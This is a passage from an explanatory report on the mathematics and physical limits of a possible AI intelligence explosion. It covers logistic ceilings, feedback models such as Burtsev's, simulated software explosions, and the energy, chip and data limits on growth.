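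In the model, growth can become explosive even without full automation of software research. It is enough for AI to take over 13% of tasks in every part of the economy, whereas 8% only doubles long-run growth. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to an explosion as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to research have diminished much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.

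These results depend heavily on the Cobb–Douglas function, which fixes the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1. At that value, as in the earlier table, more AI labour always raises output, however scarce everything else becomes. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out the bottlenecks they consider important. They report that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. But then the date of a singularity depends on how quickly automation spreads, which we can't infer from the returns to research.

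Even in their model, an economy only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity. They call the six-year case an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation and say their results are about what is possible.

The physical delays are another reason for doubt. If a chip factory takes three years to build, only two successive rounds of construction can fit into six years. Trammell's objection also applies, since rapid growth in the number of AI researchers helps only if laboratories can use them all at once.

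The economy may also grow too slowly to pay for the chips. Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the simulation, is preparing a paper about the possibility of "running out of GDP", in which productivity rises too slowly to support ever larger investments in AI research. In the six-year simulation, AI raises output and so helps to pay for its own expansion, but that requires the rest of the economy to adopt it quickly.

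People can also stop the wider loops more easily than the software loop, which runs on chips that laboratories already own. According to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from The Economist, local opposition led to at least 20 data-centre projects being cancelled in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

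## What shape does growth take as a finite resource runs out?

A feedback loop that uses up a fixed resource follows an S-shaped curve if scarcity slows it gradually. The stronger the feedback, the later and more suddenly the curve bends. Growth can still be accelerating when the level, *A*, is almost half its maximum. As before, *A* can stand for ability or algorithmic efficiency.

### From a fixed stock to an S-curve

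The bacteria in the closed flask kept doubling at full speed until their nutrient was gone. Suppose instead that they grow more slowly as nutrient gets scarce. Let *A* be the number of cells and *S* the remaining nutrient, measured in units that each make one new cell. If growth is proportional to both, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cSA, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = -cSA.$$

Every unit of nutrient that disappears becomes a cell, so *A* + *S* never changes. Calling this total *K* and writing *k* for *cK* gives

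$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right).$$

This is the logistic equation. According to *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* (2019), Verhulst proposed it in 1838, and Pearl and Lotka each rediscovered it in the 1920s. *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for inferring genetic interactions in yeast* (2014) gives the solution, which in the notation used here is

$$A(t) = \frac{K A_0 e^{kt}}{K + A_0(e^{kt} - 1)}.$$

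While *A* is small, the bracket in the equation is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The yearly gain is largest when *A* is half the ceiling *K*, and growth stops when *A* reaches *K*. Both versions of the flask end with the same number of cells, because the size of the stock determines the ceiling. One stops abruptly and the other levels off because scarcity affects the speed of growth differently in each.

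The yearly gain, plotted against time, forms a symmetrical hump. *Introduction to population dynamics and resource exploitation* (2021) identifies it as Hubbert's curve, best known from forecasts of oil production. In a research field with a fixed stock of discoveries, the number made each year would rise and fall in the same way.

The limited resource does not have to be physical. *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* reports that charitable donations also follow a logistic curve, partly because only so many people are willing to give. A good fit does not prove that the fitted ceiling, *K*, is real. *Application of Differential Equations in Projecting Growth Trajectories* (2017) warns that *K* is only a calculated limit unless somebody can connect it to a known constraint.

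### Stronger feedback, sharper turn

The logistic equation limits an exponential loop. Replacing *A* with *A*^*p* puts the same kind of ceiling on a loop of any strength:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right).$$

To find where the yearly gain peaks, differentiate the right-hand side with respect to *A* and set the result to zero:

$$pA^{p-1} - \frac{(p+1)A^p}{K} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = \frac{p}{p+1}K.$$

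The percentage growth rate is *kA*^(*p*−1)(1 − *A*/*K*). If *p* is above 1, the same method puts its peak at

$$A = \frac{p-1}{p}K.$$

If *p* is 1 or less, the percentage rate falls from the start.

The table shows a toy calculation. Every case starts at 1% of the ceiling and initially grows at just under 10% a year.

| *p* | Percentage growth peaks at | Yearly gain peaks at | Time from 1% to 10% of the ceiling | Time from 10% to 90% |
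|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | falls from the start | 50% of the ceiling | 24 years | 44 years |
| 1.5 | 33% of the ceiling | 60% | 14 years | 7 years |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 9 years | 16 months |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 5 years | 23 days |

With *p* = 2, most of the rise happens in little more than a year, after nine years of much slower growth. The percentage growth rate peaks at about 25 times its starting value.

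Without a ceiling, the same loop would reach infinity after exactly ten years. At that date, *A* in the model with a ceiling is at 28% of its limit and its growth rate is still rising. It reaches 90% less than seven months later. The hyperbola is therefore a good guide to when the rapid rise will happen, but not to the level at which it will end.

Other equations with a ceiling behave similarly. Ord subtracts a damping term from any growth function *f*:

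$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A) - \frac{f(A)^2}{K}.$$

Here growth stops where *f*(*A*) equals *K*, so with *f*(*A*) = *A*² the plateau is at the square root of *K*. The percentage rate peaks at 58% of the plateau and the yearly gain at 71%, both slightly later than in the table. Ord says damping can come from running out of room for improvement or from the strain of growing size and complexity. That strain could stall a system long before it was near perfect.

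Tsoularis, in *Analysis of Logistic Growth Models*, reviews many such curves and offers one general form that includes them. As *Analysis of a growth model inspired by Gompertz and Korf laws* (2016) presents it, with the letters changed to match those used here, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p\left[1 - \left(\frac{A}{K}\right)^b\right]^c.$$

The table uses *b* = *c* = 1. With *c* = 1, each halving of the remaining gap to the ceiling eventually takes the same time. With *c* = 2, each halving eventually takes twice as long as the one before, so growth near the ceiling is very slow. Nobody knows which value of *c* suits AI research, and the choice makes a large difference to forecasts of growth near a ceiling.

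### When the resource is a steady supply

A stock of nutrient runs out, but a power station can deliver the same amount of electricity every year. If each improvement uses a fixed amount of electricity, a constant supply limits the number of improvements made each year but not the total that can accumulate over time.

In another toy calculation, *A* starts at 1 with *p* = 2 and would reach infinity in ten years, but the power supply limits its gain to 10 units a year. *A* follows the hyperbola for nine years, until it reaches 10, and then rises in a straight line. It is 20 after ten years and 120 after twenty. The percentage growth rate climbs to 100% a year, then falls to about 8% by year twenty. If the power supply grew by 20% a year, *A* would eventually grow by 20% a year too.

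The same power station does set a ceiling on anything that needs electricity to keep running. If every AI worker needs one kilowatt, 100 megawatts can run 100,000 of them. Their knowledge can keep growing, because a discovery needs no electricity once it is written down. Better algorithms can also raise the ceiling by cutting the power each worker needs.

A population that needs upkeep can overshoot its ceiling if it grows in separate rounds. *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* gives a round-by-round version of the logistic equation in which the population can fluctuate chaotically if, when small, it would multiply by between 3.57 and 4 each round. This could happen to a fleet of AI workers if a company kept ordering chips before it knew how much power it would have. Discoveries are unlikely to behave this way, since researchers keep what they have found.

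### When discoveries raise the ceiling

Because researchers can make some improvements only once, the improvements available within any one approach to AI resemble a stock that runs out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead models the growing difficulty of improvement with a power law, so no improvement is out of reach. A fixed stock is a stricter assumption, because the effort needed for further improvement becomes infinite at *K*. But the stock may not be fixed, since a new approach can bring ideas that nobody could have used before.

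If each new approach raises the ceiling, growth becomes a series of S-curves. In a toy example, *A* grows logistically and the ceiling rises tenfold whenever *A* reaches 90% of it. Each tenfold gain then takes about twice as long as it would with no ceiling, or about three times as long if the ceiling rises only when *A* reaches 99%. Over many tenfold gains, growth looks exponential in both cases.

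The pace of breakthroughs can matter more than the strength of the loop. If the loop could make *A* grow by 100% a year with no ceiling, but breakthroughs raise the ceiling by only 20% a year, *A* settles at about 80% of the ceiling and also grows by 20% a year. A loop twice as strong would keep *A* closer to the ceiling, but *A* would grow no faster. Growth can speed up again only if AI also helps to find the breakthroughs, much as people in Kremer's model kept raising the limit that food set on population.

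*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) applies the idea to METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. The paper multiplies several S-curves together, each levelling off later than the one before, with separate curves for the underlying models and for their ability to reason. While all the curves are still rising, the product grows exponentially. The growth rate then drops each time a curve levels off. With five curves, for instance, it drops from five times the growth rate of a single curve to four times, and so on down to zero, when the product reaches a plateau.

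On this view, AI needs new breakthroughs to sustain exponential growth. But any product of a fixed number of S-curves must plateau, so the plateau follows from the choice of model, and the data can only help estimate when it will occur. The paper also dates from February 2026, before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

### Ord's ceilings and phases

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stop far below the limits of intelligence itself, although discussions of the subject sometimes assume that it would end only at those limits. He lists several places where it might stop.

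| Possible ceiling | Why growth might stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments, can lose an unbalanced game and may be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow |
| The hardware paradigm | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
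| The algorithmic paradigm | The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power |
| Training data | The available data lacks a lot of information, especially what people know but don't put into words |
| Earlier limits | Weaknesses in the AI that starts the process may stall it before any of these |

The ceilings in the hardware and algorithmic rows can move. Growth that stops at the limits of neural networks could restart if a person or an AI found a better kind of algorithm. The last row implies that two explosions could end at different levels, because they may start from systems with different weaknesses. A forecaster who assumes that an explosion ends with a near-perfectly rational system may therefore be wrong.

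Ord also sketches the order in which growth might change shape:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at roughly the pace they have set so far.
2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds of improvement get shorter, so the growth rate climbs.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again at a much faster, machine-set pace.
4. *A* approaches its ceiling and levels off.

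The fast exponential phase appears only if rounds stop getting shorter well before *A* nears its ceiling. In the earlier toy example with a month-long training run, growth settled at nearly one doubling a month only after *A* had risen about 250-fold. If the ceiling had been 100 times the starting level, *A* would have levelled off while the rounds were still shortening. Ord considers this sequence of phases plausible, but notes that the phases would differ if the gain per round followed another pattern.

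### Feedback against growing difficulty

Burtsev combines feedback, delay and a ceiling in one model. The capability measure *x* is the logarithm of how much cheaper it has become to do a fixed set of tasks. It rises at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = b\,f(x)\,e^{\Phi(x(t-\tau))}.$$

The constant *b* is the basic pace of research, and *f*(*x*) falls as further improvements get harder. The exponential is the boost from AI. It depends on the capability reached a time *τ* earlier, because a better model takes time to affect research.

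Whether the loop amplifies small gains depends on the reproduction number

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{h}.$$

Here *a* is the feedback gain, the proportional increase in research productivity per unit of *x* if nothing gets in the way. *χ* is the fraction of that increase that remains after review, testing, training and release, and *h* is the rate at which progress gets harder as *x* rises. (Burtsev writes *σ* for *h* and *r* for *b*.) If a small gain raises productivity by 3% and difficulty by 2%, then *R* is 1.5 and the gain leads to larger ones. In the standard model, *χa* is *λ* and *h* is *β*, so *R* equals the returns to research.

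The pace *b* doesn't appear in *R*, so in this model more chips or staff speed up progress without changing whether it amplifies itself. The speed of progress is therefore not evidence of whether *R* is above or below 1. Because of the delay *τ*, a small lead can grow by at most a factor of *R* in each period of length *τ*, however much is spent on research.

A fixed ceiling eventually pushes *R* below 1. Burtsev's scenarios set the ceiling at *x* = 1 and today's capability at *x* = 0, and assume that *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)². This gives

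$$h = \frac{2}{1-x},$$

which is 2 today, 4 at the halfway point, 10 at *x* = 0.8 and 20 at *x* = 0.9. It becomes infinite at the ceiling, so *R* falls to zero there as long as the feedback gain stays finite.

### From 72 years to less than six months

Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at *x* = 0.5 and superintelligence at *x* = 0.8, then compares four strengths of feedback with a case without feedback. In every case, the fraction *χ* starts at one half and rises towards 1, and the delay is half a year. The table adds starting and peak values of *R*, calculated from Burtsev's formula.

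| Scenario | Gain *a* | *R* at the start | Peak *R* | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

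In the smooth-scaling scenario, feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years even though it is too weak to amplify itself. With weak amplification, *R* is above 1 only between about *x* = 0.11 and *x* = 0.30, well before AGI. The interval still shrinks to 12 years because the later decline in *R* doesn't undo the earlier gains. In the rapid scenario, *R* is still 1.5 when the system reaches superintelligence.

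These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev states that no direct estimates exist for the feedback gain, how *χ* rises or how difficulty grows, and chose values to show different kinds of behaviour. The 24-year baseline loosely follows surveys of experts, but the 72-year gap comes from the assumed thresholds and the assumed shape of *f*. If *f* were 1 − *x* instead of (1 − *x*)², and AGI still took 24 years without feedback, the gap would be about 32 years.

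The two fastest scenarios also assume that the loop is already above the threshold. Today's loop has a strength of about 0.56 on a closely related measure, according to rough figures from Cunningham and colleagues. In Burtsev's scenarios, *R* peaks at 1.41 times its starting value, so a loop that starts at 0.56 would peak at about 0.79 and never amplify itself. A loop would have to start above 0.71 to eventually pass 1. The measurements are far too uncertain to determine which case applies.

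In the rapid scenario, superintelligence arrives 0.45 years after AGI. Improvements take half a year to affect research, so AGI contributes nothing to superintelligence, and earlier, weaker systems do all of the work. To shorten the interval from 72 years to 0.45, those systems must make research 160 times as productive on average, which a shortage of computing power for experiments could easily prevent. Burtsev acknowledges that review and experiments can become bottlenecks as research speeds up, which would lower *χ*, but in these scenarios *χ* only rises.

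A breakthrough could raise the ceiling, which would give research more room and immediately increase *R*. In the transient scenario, *R* has fallen to 0.6 by the time the system reaches superintelligence. Raising the ceiling from 1 to 2 at that point would increase *R* to 3.6 and could start a new burst of acceleration. Burtsev therefore expects that growth could come in several separate episodes.

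Burtsev also compares ways of organising the field, starting from the weak-amplification case. Closed laboratories take 10.4 years to reach AGI and another 6.1 to reach superintelligence. An open network with 20% less research effort takes 9.8 years and then another 2.8, because its members build on one another's improvements. Global competition with 20% more effort reaches AGI soonest, in 9.0 years, but then takes another 4.5 to reach superintelligence because advances pass more slowly between rival blocs. These values are illustrative too.

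### When hardware and power fall behind

The scenarios so far assume that data centres and power supplies keep up with the software. Burtsev instead assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that the supply of computing power grows by about 28% a year. The outcome then depends on how much spare capacity exists when the software reaches AGI.

With eight times the computing power that AGI needs, supply stays ahead of demand throughout the weak-amplification scenario. With twice as much as AGI needs, computing power runs short between AGI and superintelligence, and a toy calculation from the same assumptions puts that interval at 15.6 years instead of 11.8. With only three quarters of what AGI needs, the shortage delays both. In the same calculation, AGI comes 14 months late and superintelligence nearly eight years late.

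Faster software makes the shortage worse because, in the rapid scenario, the supply has almost no time to grow between the two thresholds. With only the eightfold reserve that was ample before, the interval would lengthen from less than six months to about ten years. Keeping it under six months would require a reserve of about 90 times what AGI needs.

Even this probably understates the effect, because Burtsev's hardware limit restricts which systems a company can deploy but leaves *R* unchanged. In the model, systems that nobody has the computing power to run still speed up research. Burtsev notes that computing power can also affect the feedback, but leaves that out to isolate the limit on deployment.

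### Proving that growth stays finite

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, look for conditions under which physical limits rule out a singularity. They bound the growth of capability, *I*, by a product of two factors:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \le \Phi(I)\,\phi(t).$$

The first factor, *Φ*, describes how existing capability speeds up further improvement. The second factor, *φ*, is the rate at which hardware can process information. Power limits this rate because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The speed at which data moves through memory and between machines also limits it.

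Their theorem has two conditions. The hardware must process only a finite amount in any finite period, and *Φ* must grow slowly enough that

$$\int_{I_0}^{\infty} \frac{dI}{\Phi(I)} = \infty.$$

Capability is then finite at every date. The first condition is easy to accept for any real data centre. The second is the reverse of Ord's blow-up condition, and roughly requires that feedback produce growth no faster than exponential. The theorem therefore assumes the answer to the debate's main question. If *Φ*(*I*) = *I*², capability becomes infinite even with constant power, and halving the power only doubles the time this takes.

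Multiplying the hardware limit by *Φ* also allows each processed bit to bring ever larger gains as capability rises. If each unit of capability gained instead required at least a fixed amount of processing, capability could grow at most linearly under constant power, however strong the feedback. Which assumption is right depends on how far algorithms can improve, and that can't be determined by measuring power use.

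Ruling out a singularity also does not show that capability has a ceiling. With *Φ*(*I*) = *I* and constant power, the conditions that rule out a singularity hold, yet capability can grow exponentially forever. Jafari and colleagues state that capability stays bounded if its speed has a finite upper limit, but a steady gain of one unit a year meets that condition and eventually passes every level. A ceiling requires a stronger condition, such as growth falling to zero at some level, or total processing over all time being finite, as it would be if the only fuel were a fixed stock.

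The paper also considers how borrowing limits, rising prices for chips and power, and the cost of building quickly keep capital from growing faster than exponentially. But in one worked case it lets capital become infinite at a definite date and concludes that capability can stay finite, although its own inequality implies that capability also becomes infinite on that date. The paper omits several proofs for brevity, so readers can't check all of its claims.

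A more basic problem is that capability can't become infinite on the paper's recommended measure, whether or not power is limited. The measure uses logarithms to score a system by how far its error on each benchmark lies above the lowest possible error. The score reaches a finite maximum when every error falls to that minimum.

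## How far away are the limits?

Estimates of the room left for growth run from less than two doublings for public human text to about forty for algorithms. Companies meet other limits much sooner, such as a five-year wait for gas turbines. The rough figures in the table combine published estimates with toy calculations. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings.

| Resource | Starting point | Maximum | Powers of ten | Doublings |
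|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Training an AI at the level of top human experts | Best possible training methods | about 12 | about 40 |
| Chips | Energy per operation in 2026 | Best chip of the present type | 2.5 | 8 |
| Chips | Energy per operation in 2026 | Physical minimum for ordinary logic | 6.4 | 21 |
| Electricity | Data centres in 2025 | World supply in 2025 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Electricity | Data centres in 2025 | All sunlight reaching the Earth | 6.5 | 22 |
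| Human text | 100 trillion tokens | Usable public stock | 0.5 | 1.6 |

### Algorithms and the human brain

No known law of physics gives a limit for how good a learning algorithm can be, so estimates start from human learning. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 10¹⁵ a second for 30 years. Training GPT-6, which was still hypothetical, would take 10²⁹ operations if training runs grew as much after GPT-4 as they had between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If an operation on a chip is worth as much as one in the brain, people learn with 100,000 times less computation than GPT-6 would, which leaves room for learning algorithms to become at least that much more efficient.

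Forethought thinks the limits lie beyond the human brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and they can share knowledge only through language. Evolution was also a blind search, restricted to brains that a body could feed. Davidson and Houlden estimate that improving on all this would add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use about the same figure. If capability keeps rising with effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) as it has recently, Forethought expects that much software progress to produce roughly four more jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

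One weakness of the comparison with people is that the 10²⁴ operations don't count the evolution that shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years.

A toy calculation also shows how much the midpoint would require. Twelve powers of ten below 10²⁹ is 10¹⁷ operations, which one of the newest AI chips could perform in about three seconds at its peak speed. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word), that would train a model with 100 million parameters on about 170 million tokens. That is about as much text as a person might hear and read while growing up, but the model would have less than a tenth of GPT-2's parameters. It's hard to believe that such a small model could hold top human expertise. Nine powers of ten below 10²⁹, the same chip would need 48 minutes, which seems less far-fetched.

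### A simulated software explosion

The height of the ceiling affects how much progress an explosion could bring. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, simulated what happens after AI takes over all the research at a laboratory whose stock of chips stays fixed. They repeatedly drew three inputs at random: the initial speed-up in software progress (2 to 32 times), the returns to research (*r*, from 0.4 to 3.6), and the height of the ceiling (6 to 16 powers of ten above the starting level).

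They concluded that the explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They put the chance of it fitting more than ten years of progress into less than one year at about 20%. A year of progress here means a roughly tenfold rise in effective compute, which is the recent annual pace from better software and more computing combined.

How much the ceiling matters depends on *r*, as another toy calculation shows. Suppose software used to improve 3.2-fold a year and AI initially makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes a little under a month. Assume also that no effort is duplicated (*λ* = 1) and that *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. The table shows by how many powers of ten software improves in the first year.

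| *r* at the start | Ceiling at 6 powers of ten | Ceiling at 12 | Ceiling at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 2.4 | 5.7 | 11.0 | 14.5 |

With *r* at 0.8, progress slows from the beginning and stays so far below any of the ceilings that raising them has little effect. With *r* at 1.2, Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, growth accelerates only until *r* drops below 1, which happens a sixth of the way to the ceiling. A higher ceiling delays that point. With *r* at 2.4, software covers more than 90% of the distance to the ceiling within the year, wherever the ceiling is, so the size of the explosion depends almost entirely on the ceiling.

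The ceiling is also the input with the least evidence. In a comment on the LessWrong version, a co-author said the estimate came from asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain's level, then having others review the results. The co-author agreed that the true uncertainty is far wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. It would also include lower ceilings, but those would matter less when *r* is too small for an explosion anyway.

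### From a current chip to Landauer's minimum

Physics does set a minimum for the energy that ordinary computing uses. An AND gate that outputs 0 doesn't preserve which of its inputs was 0, so that information is lost. Landauer's principle says that erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

of energy as heat, where *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

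NVIDIA's specifications for its Vera Rubin system describe a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 processors that performs up to 1.4 × 10²¹ four-bit operations a second in training. That is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation, about 25 million times Landauer's minimum, so energy efficiency would have to double nearly 25 times to reach the limit.

The comparison is loose because an operation involves far more than erasing one bit. Forethought counts about ten erasures for an eight-bit operation, which brings the gap down to some 2.5 million. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, work out how much of it the present type of chip could close. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors. Their estimate adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

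$$E = Q N_T + C L N V^2.$$

*Q* is the energy per switch, which must be ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum for a chip to store bits reliably. *N*_T is the number of transistors that switch in one operation, between 30 and 3,000. In the second term, *C* is the wires' capacitance per metre, *L* their average length, *N* their number and *V* the voltage. With every value in the middle of its range, switching and wiring each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules.

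Ho and colleagues sampled the whole range of values and estimated the best possible efficiency at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, give or take a factor of about five. They calculated that this was 200 times better than Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. It is about 340 times better than the Vera Rubin site, whose power also runs equipment other than the processors. Even a perfect chip of this type would therefore only reduce the 25-millionfold gap to about 74,000-fold.

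Ho and colleagues cite a finding by Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos that the energy efficiency of graphics processors had doubled about every 2.7 years over the previous 15 years. At that pace, efficiency would improve by the remaining factor of 340 in about 23 years. But much of Nvidia's recent gain in efficiency has come from using fewer bits. At 16-bit precision, the Vera Rubin site performs 1.6 × 10¹² operations per joule, only slightly more than the 1.4 × 10¹² of an H100 chip alone. At four bits, the site performs almost nine times as many operations per joule as at 16, but the number of bits can be halved only twice more, to one.

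Memory is another reason real chips stay far from the minimum. In figures collected by Ho and colleagues, fetching one bit from a chip's external memory takes over 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. Shrinking transistors does little to reduce the energy used to fetch data from memory.

Reversible circuits could in theory use less energy than Landauer's minimum, which applies only when information is lost, because they keep enough information to reconstruct their inputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) described them as the only way around the limit, and projected that the old trend in efficiency would reach the limit 15 to 60 years after 2016. Engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to use such circuits, so they would contribute little to an intelligence explosion that lasts a few months.

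The cost of electricity also limits how much cheaper chips can lower the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in August 2023 at $30,000 and five years of electricity for it at about $3,000. Even if the chip were free, computing on it would be only eleven times cheaper. Any further reduction would need cheaper power or better efficiency.

### From data centres to sunlight

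Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The world used 28,200 TWh, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. If data centres took all of it, they would have 58 times as much electricity, or just under six doublings.

The Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 1.5 billion TWh a year. That is 54,000 times world electricity use, which adds nearly 16 doublings, for a total of about 22. This total is a strict maximum, because capturing all the sunlight would leave none for plants.

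Forethought's figures are lower because Forethought limits AI to 10 to 30% of the world's electricity, about 100 times AI's share when the figures were published. It estimates that solar power on Earth could raise the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI 300,000 times as much energy, or about five powers of ten. Collecting all of the sun's output in space would add another nine powers of ten.

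None of these limits is close. In the IEA's central scenario, data centres use 1,000 TWh in 2030, barely double their use five years earlier. If their use kept doubling at that rate, after about 28 years they would need as much electricity as the whole world used in 2025, and after about a century as much energy as all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Extrapolating over a century is not a forecast, but it shows how little the sunlight limit can matter to an AI company planning for 2028.

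### Turbines, transformers and memory

The limits that matter to such a company are in the supply chain. The newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in* lists waits of two to three years for transformers, five years for gas turbines and one to two years for high-end memory.

More money doesn't shorten these waits by much. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. Yet the agency kept its 2030 outlook for data centres close to the previous year's because of bottlenecks in energy and chips. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* adds that orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose by 70% in 2025, which lengthens the queue before manufacturers can expand their factories.

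Electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts that it will triple by 2030, which implies average growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate.

In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, the IEA similarly expects shortages of memory, power equipment and advanced chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory) to last for years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency tracks 93 sites built for AI, whose capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts. Finishing them would raise that to about 50 gigawatts. This is only 1.6 more doublings, compared with 3.3 in the past two years. In Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have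 planned far more capacity than the grids can supply, and the IEA doesn't expect all of it to be built.

Companies can try to avoid the grid by generating their own power. But only 5.6 of the 70 gigawatts proposed at data centres are under construction, and on-site plants need turbines too.

Efficiency gains offset some of the shortage. The IEA says AI's energy efficiency per task is improving faster than efficiency ever has anywhere in the energy sector. Total power use is still rising because more people use AI, and because agents and other demanding applications need much more power per request. In a software explosion, a laboratory could keep the same power supply and put every efficiency gain into research.

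### Text, synthetic data and experiments

Human text is the resource closest to its limit. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable public stock was about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and repeated use. It expected developers to have trained on all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Leading laboratories don't publish how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell whether they have reached that point. NVIDIA's projections for Vera Rubin assume a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a company that used that much text could only triple the amount before exhausting the stock.

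The limited supply of text doesn't set a firm limit on ability, because better algorithms could learn more from the same text. In a toy calculation, someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in less than 150 million words by the age of 20. A training set of 100 trillion tokens is about half a million times as large. People also learn from sight, touch and practice, so the comparison overstates how efficiently they learn from words, but the existing text would be plentiful for an algorithm that came anywhere near their efficiency.

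Synthetic data has no fixed supply. A model can write new problems in mathematics or programming, attempt them and learn from the answers that a computer confirms, so the supply depends on computing power. Forethought counts such data as part of software progress. The method works least well where answers can't be checked quickly. A model that trains on its own unchecked essays about chemistry may learn to write better essays, but it won't learn the result of a reaction that nobody has run.

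Experiments can supply such results, but only as fast as physical processes allow. Forethought considers data from physical experiments one of the slowest parts of the software loop. It expects such data to be a small part of what drives AI progress, since most AI research happens on computers. Physical experiments could make up most of the work in chip-making, medicine or robotics.

### Distant maxima and nearby shortages

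These figures can be read to mean that the limits are too far away to matter during the first years of an explosion. The toy simulation with *r* at 1.2 and a ceiling at 12 powers of ten uses fewer than six of those powers of ten in the first year. The gain is equivalent to about a 40,000-fold increase in chips, but requires no new electrical transformers. In the same year, data centres might get 15 or 20% more electricity.

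Distant limits also leave more time to accelerate, which raises the top speed. Forethought thinks effective compute could conceivably end up doubling every day, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. At that speed, growing by 12 powers of ten would take 40 days. Ord similarly notes that hyperbolic growth may hold only for a short period and still cover an enormous range of capability.

The other reading is that practical limits will slow growth long before physical ones do. The case for this is very strong where progress depends on hardware. Sunlight may allow 22 doublings of data-centre power, but companies will struggle to achieve more than about one by 2030. AI might shorten construction times later, but it would first have to rely on factories and grids built for slower growth.

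The two readings conflict mainly over software, where *r* matters more than the distance to the ceiling. With *r* at 0.8 and the same ceiling, the toy simulation still gains a factor of about 70 in the first year, but progress slows from eight times the old pace to less than twice the old pace. Further growth then depends mostly on new chips and power, which arrive at the rate the IEA projects. The same could happen even with a higher *r* if experiments need a lot of computing power, as the sceptics about substitution argue.

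Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* takes a position between the two. It considers it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly after taking over all AI research, since the known bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent this. It is much more doubtful that a large number of such systems could then produce radical physical technologies within a couple of years. This position fits the figures here better than either reading alone. A burst of software progress could run for months on existing chips and power, but an explosion that has to build its own hardware would have to wait behind existing orders for turbines.

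## Can early data show whether growth will explode or level off?

Early data usually can't show how growth will end, because curves with very different endings look almost the same at first. In a toy calculation, two quantities follow logistic curves that start at 1 and initially grow at a rate of 1 per year. One has a ceiling of a thousand and the other a million. After four years they stand at about 52 and 55, so a 5% measurement error can hide a thousandfold difference between the ceilings.

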